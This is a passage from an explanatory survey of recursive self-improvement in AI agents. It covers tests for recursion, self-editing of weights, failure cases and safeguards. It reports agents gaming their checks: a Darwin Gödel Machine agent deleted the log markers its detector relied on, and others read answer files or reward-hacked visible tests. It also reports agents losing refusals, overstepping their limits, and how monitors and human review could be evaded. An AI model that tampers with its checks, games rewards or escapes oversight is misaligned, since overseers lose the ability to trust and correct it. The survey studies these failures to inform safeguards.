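Two papers from 2026 define recursive improvement broadly enough to include such arrangements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says it can involve people, several AI agents and automated evaluators, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for further improvement. *From AGI to ASI* applies the term to AI research as a whole, and explains that "self" means only that the process acts on itself.

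A system therefore doesn't need to edit its own code to improve recursively, nor is doing so sufficient. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy whose lowest level includes viruses that rewrite their own code without getting better at anything. The next level, weak recursive self-improvement, covers systems that raise their performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. At the highest level, strong recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at improving. The paper concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached that level.

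### How to test for recursion

A rising score does not by itself show recursion. Suppose a fixed program improves an agent from 40% to 50%, then to 57% and then to 61%. Each round builds on the last, but the program that makes the improvements stays the same. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026), likewise says that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. It calls for separate criteria for higher task scores, abilities that last, and better update procedures.

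*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots and other physical systems, sets out four levels of evidence. The levels also apply to software agents, as the examples in the last column illustrate.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The system adapts during one task | Live-SWE-agent writes a tool and later discards it |
| L1 | Gains last into later, independent attempts | Voyager reuses stored skills in a new world |
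| L2 | The system's own changes to its improvement process persist and govern later updates | DGM agents inherit better editing tools |
| L3 | The changed improver does better than the old one under controlled conditions | Meta agents from Hyperagents produce better graders in a new field |

The evidence for Hyperagents at L3 is limited, because much of the measured gain may have come from fixing the format of the answers. A stricter test would work as follows:

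1. The researchers fix the tasks, the evaluator and the foundation model.
2. They give the old and new improvers copies of the same starting agents, which neither has worked on before.
3. They give both the same amount of computation, not just the same number of iterations.
4. They compare the resulting agents on held-out tasks, and repeat the experiment enough times to rule out luck.

Let I₀ be the old improver, I₁ the new one, A a starting agent and J an agent's score on the held-out tasks. The new improver is better at this job if

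J(I₁(A)) > J(I₀(A)).

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison and adds two tests. In the first, researchers keep the improver but withhold knowledge from earlier repairs, to see whether that knowledge helps. In the second, they check whether an improved improver is also better at improving itself.

One way to check this is to have I₀ and I₁ each revise I₁, and compare the two revised programs as improvers. Suppose I₀ can raise an agent's score from 40% to 50%, and I₁ can raise the same agent's score to 56%. Suppose also that the version of I₁ revised by I₀ raises the score to 57%, and the version revised by I₁ itself raises it to 61%. Then I₁ is better than I₀ at improving improvers as well as agents. Researchers would have to continue for several generations to find out whether the gains compound.

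The resources used to find the new improver matter too, and Lu recommends recording them separately. If finding I₁ took 1,000 tests, and I₁ needs ten fewer tests than I₀ to improve each agent, it must improve 100 agents to make up for those 1,000 tests. Lu also recommends checking whether the new agents have lost any abilities.

The improvement@k measure in Hyperagents comes closest to this test, but Zhang and colleagues did not hold computation equal or follow the measure over several generations. Lu describes a similar distinction that Duan and colleagues draw between systems that inherit and reuse changes to their improvement mechanism and systems whose changes demonstrably lead to better successors. Duan and colleagues consider it an open question whether such gains can accumulate reliably over generations.

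Wen and colleagues similarly conclude that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings, and that no one has shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### What self-editing cannot add

Lu proves a limit that applies however well an agent rewrites itself. The proof concerns decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether a number is prime. A program decides a problem if it stops and gives the right answer for every input.

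Let A stand for everything an agent can consult outside itself, such as a database or a teacher. Lu writes C(A) for the set of problems that some program with access to A could decide, given unlimited time and memory. Lu shows that if an agent's rewriting process runs as an ordinary computation with access to A, the agent can never decide a problem outside C(A).

The proof treats the agent's entire changeable state as data: its solver, memory, training code, evaluator and improver. If sₜ is this state at step t, and T is the procedure that carries out each step, then

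sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ), where T may consult A.

A single ordinary program with access to A can simulate this whole process, including every change the agent makes to its own improver. That program can decide any problem the agent can decide after a million rewrites, so the problem was in C(A) from the start. C(A) never includes the problem of determining, for every program that can consult A, whether it will eventually stop, so an agent cannot solve that problem however much it edits itself.

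New outside information can enlarge the set even if the agent's code stays the same. An agent that passes questions to a new source can answer whatever that source can answer. Lu therefore points out that a frozen language model does not guarantee fixed resources. The DGM's agents also get information from code repositories and test results, so applying the theorem to them requires counting those as part of A.

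The limit still allows much practical progress, because C(A) ignores time and memory. A program that needs a billion years and one that needs a second can decide exactly the same problems. Lu's example is an agent that stores more and more answers in a table, so it can quickly answer a growing range of questions that a slower program could already have answered.

Reliability can improve in the same way. A program could in principle pass all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified by storing a correct solution to each, so the theorem does not rule out any score on that benchmark. The DGM improved by finding better programs within C(A), and the theorem does not limit how many such programs exist or how quickly an agent can find them.

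In one of Lu's experiments, a program had to identify a hidden rule with 12 unknown bits by asking a teacher questions, and it could revise its list of planned questions. Lu measured the share of inputs the program could already answer with certainty, averaged over the course of learning. After the most common inputs changed, the program scored 50% when it could revise its list and 9% when the list was frozen. A simple fixed rule that chose the most informative question each time scored 53% and inspected only one sixty-fifth as many samples.

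### Changing the model's weights

A frozen language model limits what any scaffold can achieve. Changing the model's weights could raise that limit, but it also makes the task agent and the meta agent harder to separate, because the same weights can be used to solve tasks and to write the next change.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training material. Given a new text or a few examples of a task, the model produces a "self-edit", which can restate the information or specify how to train. MIT News reports that the model can choose its training data, learning rate and number of training rounds. Ordinary training code then uses the self-edit to update the weights.

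A second loop uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to write better self-edits. For example, the model might read an article and write out ten facts that follow from it. SEAL trains the model on these facts and then tests it on related questions. If the scores improve, the second loop makes similar self-edits more likely. For absorbing new knowledge, Zweiger and colleagues reward only the most helpful of several candidate self-edits. The model therefore gets better at part of the improvement process, while people still supply the training algorithms and the tests.

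In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training step. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights, its marked answers to maths problems and a workspace for running Python code. The model could inspect the numbers inside its network while it worked on a problem, write code to change its weights, and run the original and edited versions on the same problems. The workspace blocked ordinary training methods.

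In one session, the model compared 20 answers that it had finished with 20 that had run out of tokens. It found a direction u in its internal states that separated the two groups, and weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices W of an early layer:

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW.

This raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In eight later sessions, the researchers' software also checked each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted three edits and withdrew in the other five sessions. The best edit added 0.5 to the same setting in every layer of one type and reached 63.8%.

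The edits seem to have helped mainly by getting the model to finish its answers. At the start of the session with the 5% edit, about 80% of answers had run out of tokens, but 96% of the completed ones were correct. On one problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times. Fewer answers ran out of tokens with the best edit, which made the model more reliable but is not evidence that it had learned more mathematics. The best edit changes only one setting, so trying different values for that setting would be an obvious baseline.

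Fan and colleagues say the model "keeps getting better" over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The three submitted edits happened to come in order of increasing accuracy, which would occur by chance one time in six. Fan and colleagues leave having the edited model run the next session for future work. A direct test of recursion would have the original and edited models each try to improve the same third model, with the same number of test runs.

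The researchers also copied the model and replaced eight rows of one matrix in the copy with random noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix but also changed 19 healthy ones. Its repair raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Repairing only the faulty matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

Among smaller models in the same family, the 2-billion-weight model made no edits, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight models made random changes that left them unable to solve any problems. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they tested each smaller model in only two sessions, one on its own weights and one on a damaged copy. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the Rio Times' automated newsroom, found no independent replication as of 26 November.

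A model can also add to its own architecture. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a layer of code that reads the model's internal states, and that its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. This is the company's own early result, and one such improvement does not show that the changed model is better at making the next one.

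### AI-led research in laboratories

AI companies also use their models to help develop new ones. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026. This figure measures Claude's share of the code, not how much faster research has become or whether each new model speeds it up more than the last.

AI can write a large share of the code and still speed up research only modestly. If writing code takes 40% of a research project's time and AI reduces that to zero, the project takes 60% as long as before, so research is at most 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Chen and colleagues note that, in Anthropic's account, choosing which problems to work on still slows the process. They also warn that outsiders know only what the companies choose to publish.

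Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose a new model improves AI systems by 10%, and each improvement leads to another that is r times as large. If r is 0.5, the later gains are 5%, 2.5% and so on, and they add up to only another 10%. If r is 1.2, the next gains are 12% and 14.4%, and the process speeds up. The value of r can fall as research gets harder.

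To estimate r, researchers would need to compare how much progress successive models produce given the same computing power and the same amount of human help. The share of code that AI writes and the share of research it carries out do not measure r, because both could rise to nearly 100% while r stayed below one.

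## What has gone wrong when agents modified themselves

Failures in self-modifying agents have three main causes. A score may reward something other than what the designers wanted. An agent's changes may affect behaviour that no score measures, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. Or the agent may learn from material it should not have trusted. Ordinary AI systems have these problems too, but a self-modifying agent can save the results in its code, memory or weights, where they affect later tasks.

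### Test results that the model invented

Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that powered the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) on SWE-bench, sometimes generated false reports of running tools when conversations got very long. Normally the model requests a tool, and the agent's code runs it and returns the output. In these cases the model wrote both the request and the output as ordinary text. One log lists six passing tests for a change to Django, although none had run, and includes an explanation that a total time of 0.001 seconds was to be expected.

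The false log then misled the agent because it stayed in the conversation the model read before its next step. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, reports that the agent later believed its changes had passed all the tests.

Sakana AI calls the invented log reward hacking, but the paper's term, hallucination, fits better. The agent's benchmark score came from hidden tests of the code it wrote, so the log could not raise it. The false text came from a frozen model, so self-modification did not cause it.

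### A perfect score from a disabled detector

Zhang and colleagues then ran the DGM separately to see whether it could fix the problem. To detect made-up tool calls, they had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model imitating a tool call would tend to copy the markers too, so markers in the model's own text showed that a call was fake.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench problems and could score up to two points on each. It earned one point if its log had no detected fakes, and a second if it also used tools in every call to Claude. Its final score was the average over the three problems.

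The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67, which would match full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had improved how tool use was recorded, then tried several fixes, such as deleting claimed tool output when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judged that agent 96 had somewhat reduced the problem without cheating.

Agent 114 got the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second removed the code that added the markers, although the instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the detector found nothing.

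The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. But the detector depended on markers produced by the agent's own code. Keeping an evaluator fixed and hidden is therefore not enough if an agent can change the evidence the evaluator uses.

Sakana AI says the team caught the change quickly because the DGM records every edit in a lineage. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have chosen agent 114 as the best solution. The edit looks like routine tidying, with a comment about using a structured format instead of text markers. The agent broke an instruction and defeated the test, but we can't tell from the edit whether the model intended to cheat.

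### Higher scores without better results

Other self-improvement loops have produced similarly misleading scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early runs in which agents could open files that contained the expected answers. Across six sets of tests, the affected runs all scored 100%, while clean runs scored from 35.3% to 88.9%. The cheating was discovered because the affected agents also passed a test that was impossible to pass honestly.

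*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measured how often scores rise without a real improvement. Agents worked on GPU kernels and algorithm problems with visible tests, and the researchers checked the results on hidden tests. In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the algorithm runs, the visible score rose but the hidden one did not. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This measure also counts honest attempts that happened to suit only the visible tests, so the figures don't show how often agents deliberately cheated.

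Those agents were optimising other programs, so a flawed score can cause trouble even without self-modification. But when agents modify themselves, *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, later versions inherit the components an agent has tampered with, so the damage can build up. Any child of agent 114 would start without the markers, and its own log would look clean from the beginning.

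*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a system can get steadily worse while every change it accepts raises its measured score. For example, each edit to a coding agent might add a special case for one visible test and make the rest of its code slightly less reliable. Its score on the visible tests might rise from 50% to 52% and then 54%, while its success rate on new problems falls from 50% to 49% and then 48%. This can happen without an attacker or any change in the agent's goals.

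*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that the DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents are all exposed to reward hacking because their evaluation criteria stay fixed. But in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, later agents in a lineage repeatedly selected on a fixed score did less reward hacking than earlier ones. The agents were tested on GPU kernels, a kind of task that had played no part in selecting them. They tried to speed up each kernel on its own, and the researchers then measured how much of the speed-up remained when the kernels ran in training programs for three neural networks, covering 38 combinations of kernel and program. The researchers could not identify which code changes had reduced the reward hacking.

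These results are also mixed on whether stronger systems game their evaluations more. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites experiments from 2022 in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more effectively, and real performance dropped sharply beyond a certain level of capability. The lineage of research agents seems to show the opposite trend. The DGM experiment was a single run scored on three problems, so it shows that an agent can disable a detector but not how often a stronger agent would do so.

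### Safety losses that no score measured

The next failures involve behaviour that the score doesn't measure at all. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean unintended and harmful changes during self-improvement. The paper tests four parts of an agent that can change: the model's weights, the memory, the tools, and the workflow, which is the arrangement of calls to the model.

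To study changes to the weights, they tested Absolute Zero's models on collections of harmful requests before and after self-training. Every model became less safe. When they repeated the training on two models for 200 steps, safety declined gradually rather than suddenly. Absolute Zero rewards correct answers about code, so its reward does nothing to preserve a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

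Another self-trained system, SEAgent, operates a computer. After training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

To study memory, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B attempt SWE-bench problems for three rounds and save strategies that seemed useful. To study workflow, they used AFlow, a program that searches for better arrangements of model calls, to optimise a simple coding agent for 20 iterations. They tested both agents with requests for harmful code.

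| Change and measure | Before | After | After a partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory test, refusals fell by 45 points but successful harmful requests rose by only 20, which means many of the lost refusals did not lead to working harmful code. The new workflow, which looked harmless, had the model write three answers and then chose among them with a bias toward detailed ones. A more detailed answer to a harmful request can do more damage.

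The two remedies in the table were short additions to prompts. One told the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and the other told the choosing step to consider safety. Extra safety training of the weights raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

Memory also caused trouble when agents stored lessons from misleading rewards. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved stably for many rounds, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn good ratings. With that lesson in memory, it made a habit of granting refunds.

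Shao and colleagues studied this effect more closely with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request. In one, an agent whose past reassurances had earned good ratings told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro put past ratings ahead of people's interests in over 60% of cases, and no model did so without the histories. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the test measures how models respond to misleading histories, not how often agents would acquire them.

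To test how agents make and reuse tools, the researchers gave them pairs of similar tasks. The first encouraged the agent to write a reusable tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second put the tool to a riskier use, such as unpacking an archive designed to write files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

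The published results for these pairs do not include agents that wrote new code for the second task, so much of the problem may be ordinary insecure programming. When an agent saves a tool, one mistake in it can affect many later tasks.

### Comparisons with agents that did not change

Studies in 2026 used better controls to test whether an agent's own experience causes the loss of safety. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Absolute Zero team) let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks. On the web-browsing benchmark, for example, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

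A longer prompt can change a model's behavior whatever it contains, so the researchers also replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. In a second version of the experiment, where agents kept adding to their memories, GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the experience and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the experience mattered, not just its length. Most of it described how to complete tasks, which seems to have made the agents more inclined to act rather than refuse.

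Part of the increase came from agents becoming more competent. In tests with household robots, better formatting alone explained about 18% to 39% of the cases in which a safe response became unsafe, depending on the model. In those cases, the earlier agent's response had counted as safe only because the agent could not produce a usable answer.

When agents also saved examples of refusing harmful requests, they became safer but started to refuse harmless ones too. Without such examples, the rate at which they carried out harmful requests rose quickly and stayed high. In runs of over 800 steps, safety declined further and did not recover.

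*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update themselves with copies that could not. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. Each of the 48 sequences began with tasks the self-updating agent could learn from, followed by tasks that tested both agents' safety. One self-updating agent, for example, wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked to, instead of by default.

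The researchers in this study searched for tasks on which self-updating agents would fail and fixed agents would not. In the resulting safety tests, the self-updating agents failed 316 of 720 and the fixed agents failed none. Because the tasks were selected this way, these figures don't show how often either kind of agent fails in general. Among all the tasks tried during the search, the self-updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed agents failed 833 (24%).

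Much of the problem exists without self-modification. Both agents failed in 591 cases, only the self-updating agent failed in 514, and only the fixed agent failed in 242. Updating therefore caused more failures than it prevented, but this comparison may overstate the difference because the search kept rewriting tasks to make the self-updating agent fail.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that models that at first followed their safety training quickly abandoned it in test environments that repeatedly rewarded breaking the rules. This shows how feedback can change behaviour after deployment, but it doesn't show how often real users would reward rule-breaking.

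It is tempting to extend these losses over many generations. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each generation complied with safety rules 1% less often than the last, compliance would fall by about 40% after 50 generations:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the loss is constant. Zhao and colleagues saw most of the harm appear early, while Shao and colleagues saw both a gradual decline and a sudden one. The effect appeared in both small and leading models, so stronger agents would plausibly also lose safety if nothing measured it. But we can't use these experiments to predict how quickly that would happen in an agent that redesigns itself over hundreds of generations, since most of them changed only one part of an agent at a time.

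### Material that an agent should not have trusted

An agent that learns from outside material can also pick up flaws from it. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. When the prompt told it to assess safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, and another model rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. The low initial rates therefore reflect missing instructions as well as an inability to recognise the danger, but even with the instructions, these two models failed to refuse about three in ten malicious samples.

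*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent saves an unsafe procedure as a skill. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files again. Without the saved skill, it handles the second request safely.

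To test this, the researchers alternated harmful tasks with related harmless ones and let the agent update its skills after every three tasks. They then erased everything except the skill library and gave the agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm while doing these tasks. Checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them reduced this harm from 21.3% to 4.0% for one agent.

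Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that a contaminated benchmark can introduce flaws into a self-modifying coding agent, and that these flaws often remain even after further improvement on clean benchmarks.

Self-modification can carry the damage from untrusted material into tasks where that material is no longer present. The experiments by Mao and colleagues are strong evidence of this, because only the skill library survived between sessions. The rates for stronger systems are much less certain, since all the agents in those experiments ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. A more capable model might recognise more unsafe procedures before saving them, but it might also more reliably carry out the ones it missed.

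## Safeguards for agents that modify themselves

Researchers who let agents edit themselves usually combine several safeguards, because each addresses only some failures. In the Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues put the evaluator beyond the agents' reach, hid the test tasks, ran all generated code in sandboxes with limited resources, logged every change and supervised the runs. They warn that these safeguards may become strained or unworkable as self-improving systems grow more capable.

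### Evaluators and held-out tests

An evaluator that agents cannot edit prevents them from rewriting the code that calculates their score, which is the most direct kind of cheating. It doesn't help when the score is a poor measure of what the designers want, or when it depends on evidence that the agent produces. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) agent that removed the markers from its log got a perfect score without changing the detector. A more robust evaluator would gather its own evidence, for example by having the sandbox, rather than the agent's code, record each tool call.

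Held-out tests show whether an agent has merely adapted to the tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues point out that keeping the held-out tasks for the final evaluation prevents leakage but doesn't stop agents from gaming the training score. For example, if an agent that reviews papers gains points through a trick that works only on the papers used in the search, the search will favour that agent and its descendants throughout the run. The held-out test will reveal the problem only at the end.

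A held-out test also misses any flaw that it shares with the training tasks. In an appendix on safety, Zhang and colleagues note that their paper-reviewing agents learn to reproduce past decisions, including any biases in them. If past reviewers undervalued unfashionable topics, an agent that did the same would score well on training and test papers alike. The researchers recommend using several different measures and replacing the tests regularly. Regular replacement helps because a held-out test becomes less informative each time someone uses it to choose between agents. If 20 agents can each solve 50% of the tasks, the highest score on a 100-task test will average about 59% through luck alone.

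Neither safeguard covers behaviour that the score doesn't measure, such as the loss of refusals that Shao and colleagues found. A separate test with harmful requests could detect that loss, but only for the kinds of request it contains.

### Sandboxes and resource limits

A sandbox limits the damage an agent's code can do. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in Docker containers (isolated software environments) with a restricted workspace and no general access to outside networks. A faulty command could delete the agent's own files but not the researchers'.

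Running code in a sandbox does not make it safe to use elsewhere. A skill that sends private files to an outside address would fail in a container without a network connection but work on a user's computer. Sandboxes also need some outside connections. Hyperagents, for instance, have to reach language models that run on other companies' computers.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes several incidents in 2026 in which leading companies' models got past safeguards and sandboxes during testing. OpenAI later published guidelines for reinforcement-learning training, which, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend using models from the training run itself to look for holes in the sandbox and in every service the sandbox can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published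 in November 2026, treats sandboxing as one layer of protection alongside alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful actions.

Limits on time, memory and computation stop endless loops and searches that use more resources than expected. They don't prevent harmful changes that take few resources to make, such as deleting the few lines that add markers to a log. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) suggests also limiting how complex or novel each new result can be compared with the last. This could keep individual changes small enough to understand, although many small changes can add up to a large one.

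### Records of every change

A complete lineage lets researchers trace a fault to the edit that introduced it, find the descendants that inherited it and return to an earlier version. It doesn't prevent the fault, and it helps only if someone checks it. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file. The agent's behaviour gradually changed, but nobody noticed for two weeks.

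The agent must also be unable to alter the record. OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts, which prevents anyone from changing an entry later. But the original entry could still be false if the model invented a test result, so the software that runs the tools should write the record instead of relying on the model's account.

Programmers can review a 20-line edit to a scaffold much more easily than an update to a model's weights, which may alter billions of numbers without making clear how the model's behaviour will change. Sheth and colleagues add that open-ended runs are hard to reproduce, because a small early difference can lead to very different later results. Researchers therefore can't easily test whether an edit caused a failure by repeating the run without it.

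### How many changes people can read

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, but they have limited time. The DGM's main run produced 80 agents in about two weeks, roughly six a day. At 15 minutes per change, one person could have read every change by spending about an hour and a half a day.

Suppose a larger system makes 400 changes a day, and six reviewers each spend five hours a day reading them. The share they can read is

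(6 × 5 × 60)/(400 × 15) = 1,800/6,000 = 30%.

The table shows how this share depends on the assumptions.

| Changes per day | Minutes per review | Share that six reviewers can read |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 100% |
| 400 | 15 | 30% |
| 400 | 45 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 15 | 3% |

If reviewers read a random 30% of the changes and recognise four-fifths of the harmful ones they read, they will catch 24% of all harmful changes on average. Agents also inherit unread changes. In a lineage of ten changes, the chance that reviewers have read all of them is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

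Reviewers could instead wait until the search ends and read only the changes in the lineage of the agent they want to use. Reviewing ten changes would take two and a half hours. This is practical before release, but it offers no protection during the run.

An automatic monitor could also select which changes people read. Suppose 4 of the 400 changes are harmful, and the monitor flags three-quarters of the harmful changes and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 23 changes, which people could read in less than six hours. Reviewers would catch an average of 2.4 of the 4 harmful changes, compared with about one if they picked at random. Sheth and colleagues similarly propose that inexpensive monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable supervisors. But if agents learn to make changes that the monitor doesn't flag, people will never see the most important ones.

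The growth of automated research makes this problem more pressing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. If an agent-workday is also eight hours, a person who only reviewed agents' work would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it.

Human review might fail even when reviewers have enough time. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, warns that people might stop understanding the self-improvement process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a program has labelled the defendant high-risk. He argues that if judges already tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people would find it even harder to resist a superhuman system's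 arguments.

Reviewers must also be able to stop the agent. In another OpenClaw incident that Sheth and colleagues describe, the agent shortened its stored context and lost an instruction to ask before acting. It began deleting a user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. OpenAI's guidelines recommend live monitoring that can automatically pause a training run and alert someone on call.

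### Control and creativity

Stricter safeguards may also make an open-ended system less inventive. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that control and creativity are in tension because designers influence open-ended search only indirectly. Designers set up conditions that they hope will lead to good results, whereas in ordinary training they reward the result they want.

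Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the designer's aim from the incentives built into the search and from the resulting agents' goals. To illustrate, they imagine that biological evolution was meant to produce beneficial intelligence. Its actual incentive was survival and reproduction, and it produced people who want food and sex but also use birth control. Much of what people value, such as art and justice, goes beyond reproduction. Tying agents tightly to the search's incentives might therefore remove some of the best results, while leaving them free makes their goals hard to predict.

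The paper also compares two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share all their findings. In the other, a central agency controls their topics and limits what they can share. The first society will probably discover more, including better weapons, and the second may make little progress. Real societies have options between these extremes, and Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of computer-security researchers, who try to disclose software flaws responsibly.

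Examples from biology don't settle how much control is possible. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but cane toads brought to Australia to solve a problem failed to solve it and caused widespread damage. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore make few firm recommendations and propose experiments instead. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, copy its state and continue each copy with different random numbers to see how far the results diverge. In another, they would try to use MAP-Elites to find good designs in some cells of its grid without ever finding high-scoring ones in a forbidden set of cells. Such experiments could measure how much a search loses when it is controlled.

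Hyperagents keeps some parts fixed, which limits how fully the system can modify itself. When Zhang and colleagues let agents edit one of these parts, the rule for choosing parents, the results were no better than with the hand-written rule. This is a little evidence that keeping control of such parts doesn't worsen results, although a longer or more varied search might give a different answer.

### Whether unpredictability makes a system unsafe

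Sheth and colleagues argue that unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended. They start from Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition, under which an observer who stops learning will always face later results that are harder to predict. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from a result A, and let ε be the most harm the designers will accept. A safety check made at time t can then fail in the following way:

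Rₜ(A₁) ≤ ε, but Rₜ(A₂) > ε,

where the system produces A₂ later than A₁. Approving today's agent, in other words, does not establish that its descendants will be safe.

This is a good argument for repeated testing, but novelty doesn't imply danger. A new obstacle course, for example, can surprise an observer without harming anyone. The definition also requires results to be learnable, so an observer who keeps watching should get better at predicting them. Whether supervision can keep up depends on how quickly the observer learns and how quickly the system changes.

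Sheth and colleagues also claim that designers cannot maximise safety, speed and novelty together, because improving any two makes the third worse. They support this with reasoning and examples, not measurements. But a better monitor might improve safety without slowing the search or reducing its novelty, at least in systems whose current safeguards are poor.

They also consider the objection that safety measures might not work or could delay valuable research. They reply that they don't want to restrict all open-ended research, and that identifying risks early could prevent accidents and excessive regulation afterwards. They would allow freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or medicine, where failures can be severe or irreversible.

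### Improving AI together with people

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers build AI that does research with people, instead of AI that improves itself without them. People and AI would choose problems, design tests, run experiments and analyse errors together. Developers would measure and train AI's ability to collaborate, much as they have done with coding. Foerster is also a co-author of Hyperagents.

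Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster than autonomous self-improvement because people and AI currently have different strengths, and safer because people could guide the work at every stage. They present no experiment that compares the two approaches, and the claim about speed may hold only for a while. They expect AI to overtake people at more and more tasks, and waiting for a human decision could then slow research down. A company that removed that step would gain an advantage.

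The safety claim depends on whether people can keep following the work. Training AI to collaborate could help. In the earlier example, clearer explanations that cut review time from 45 minutes to 15 would raise the share of changes people can read from 10% to 30%. Persuasive but misleading explanations would reduce safety, because reviewers would approve changes they hadn't understood.

Weston and Foerster still expect the eventual result to be a self-improving superintelligence. Their proposal therefore postpones the problem of controlling such a system and gives people more opportunities to prepare for it.

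### Whether self-improvement could make AI safer

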